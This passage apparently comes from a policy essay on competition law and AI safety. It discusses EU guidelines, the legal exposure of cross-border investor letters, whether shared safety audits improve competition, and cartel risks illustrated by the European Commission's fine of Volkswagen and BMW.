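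The European Commission's 2023 guidelines define sustainability more broadly, including social goals such as human rights. An agreement that restricts competition can still be legal if it brings real benefits, restricts competition no more than necessary, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits and leaves enough competition in the market. Consumers here are the people who buy the product concerned. AI might meet the fair-share condition more easily than many industries, because AI users are largely the same people whom an AI catastrophe would harm. The developers would still have to prove that a delay was necessary, and stricter testing might achieve the same benefit.

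The guidelines also describe standards that are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies must be free to stay out of such a standard or to exceed it, and they must not exchange sensitive information unnecessarily. A standard for safety audits could meet these conditions.

None of this protects a company from American law if its agreement affects American customers. Breed, Fleury and colleagues warn that cross-border agreements may therefore run into legal trouble. For example, if a London pension fund and a New York one signed the same letter to a developer, a plaintiff could sue over it in Texas.

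### Whether safety standards help competition

Under the rule of reason, investors can defend a standard by showing that it makes competition work better. A hospital buying an AI system can compare prices and speed, but it can't easily tell which developer has better security, so developers have too little reason to spend money on security. If all of them published the results of the same independent audit, the hospital could choose the safer product and the developers would have to compete on safety. This is a good argument for audits and incident reports.

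Competition on quality works less well for catastrophic risk, because it improves what customers want, and universal owners worry most about harm to people who aren't customers. A hospital buying an AI system cares whether the system leaks its patients' records, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen, because the hospital would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

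Standards can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If an audit costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20%. Investors could reduce this problem by asking for stricter audits only of the most capable models.

A common standard can discourage companies from doing better. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, which all three knew how to do. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. AI developers could similarly write their own standard for safety tests and agree not to exceed it. Investors who publish a standard should state that it is a minimum and that they will keep comparing developers on how far they exceed it.
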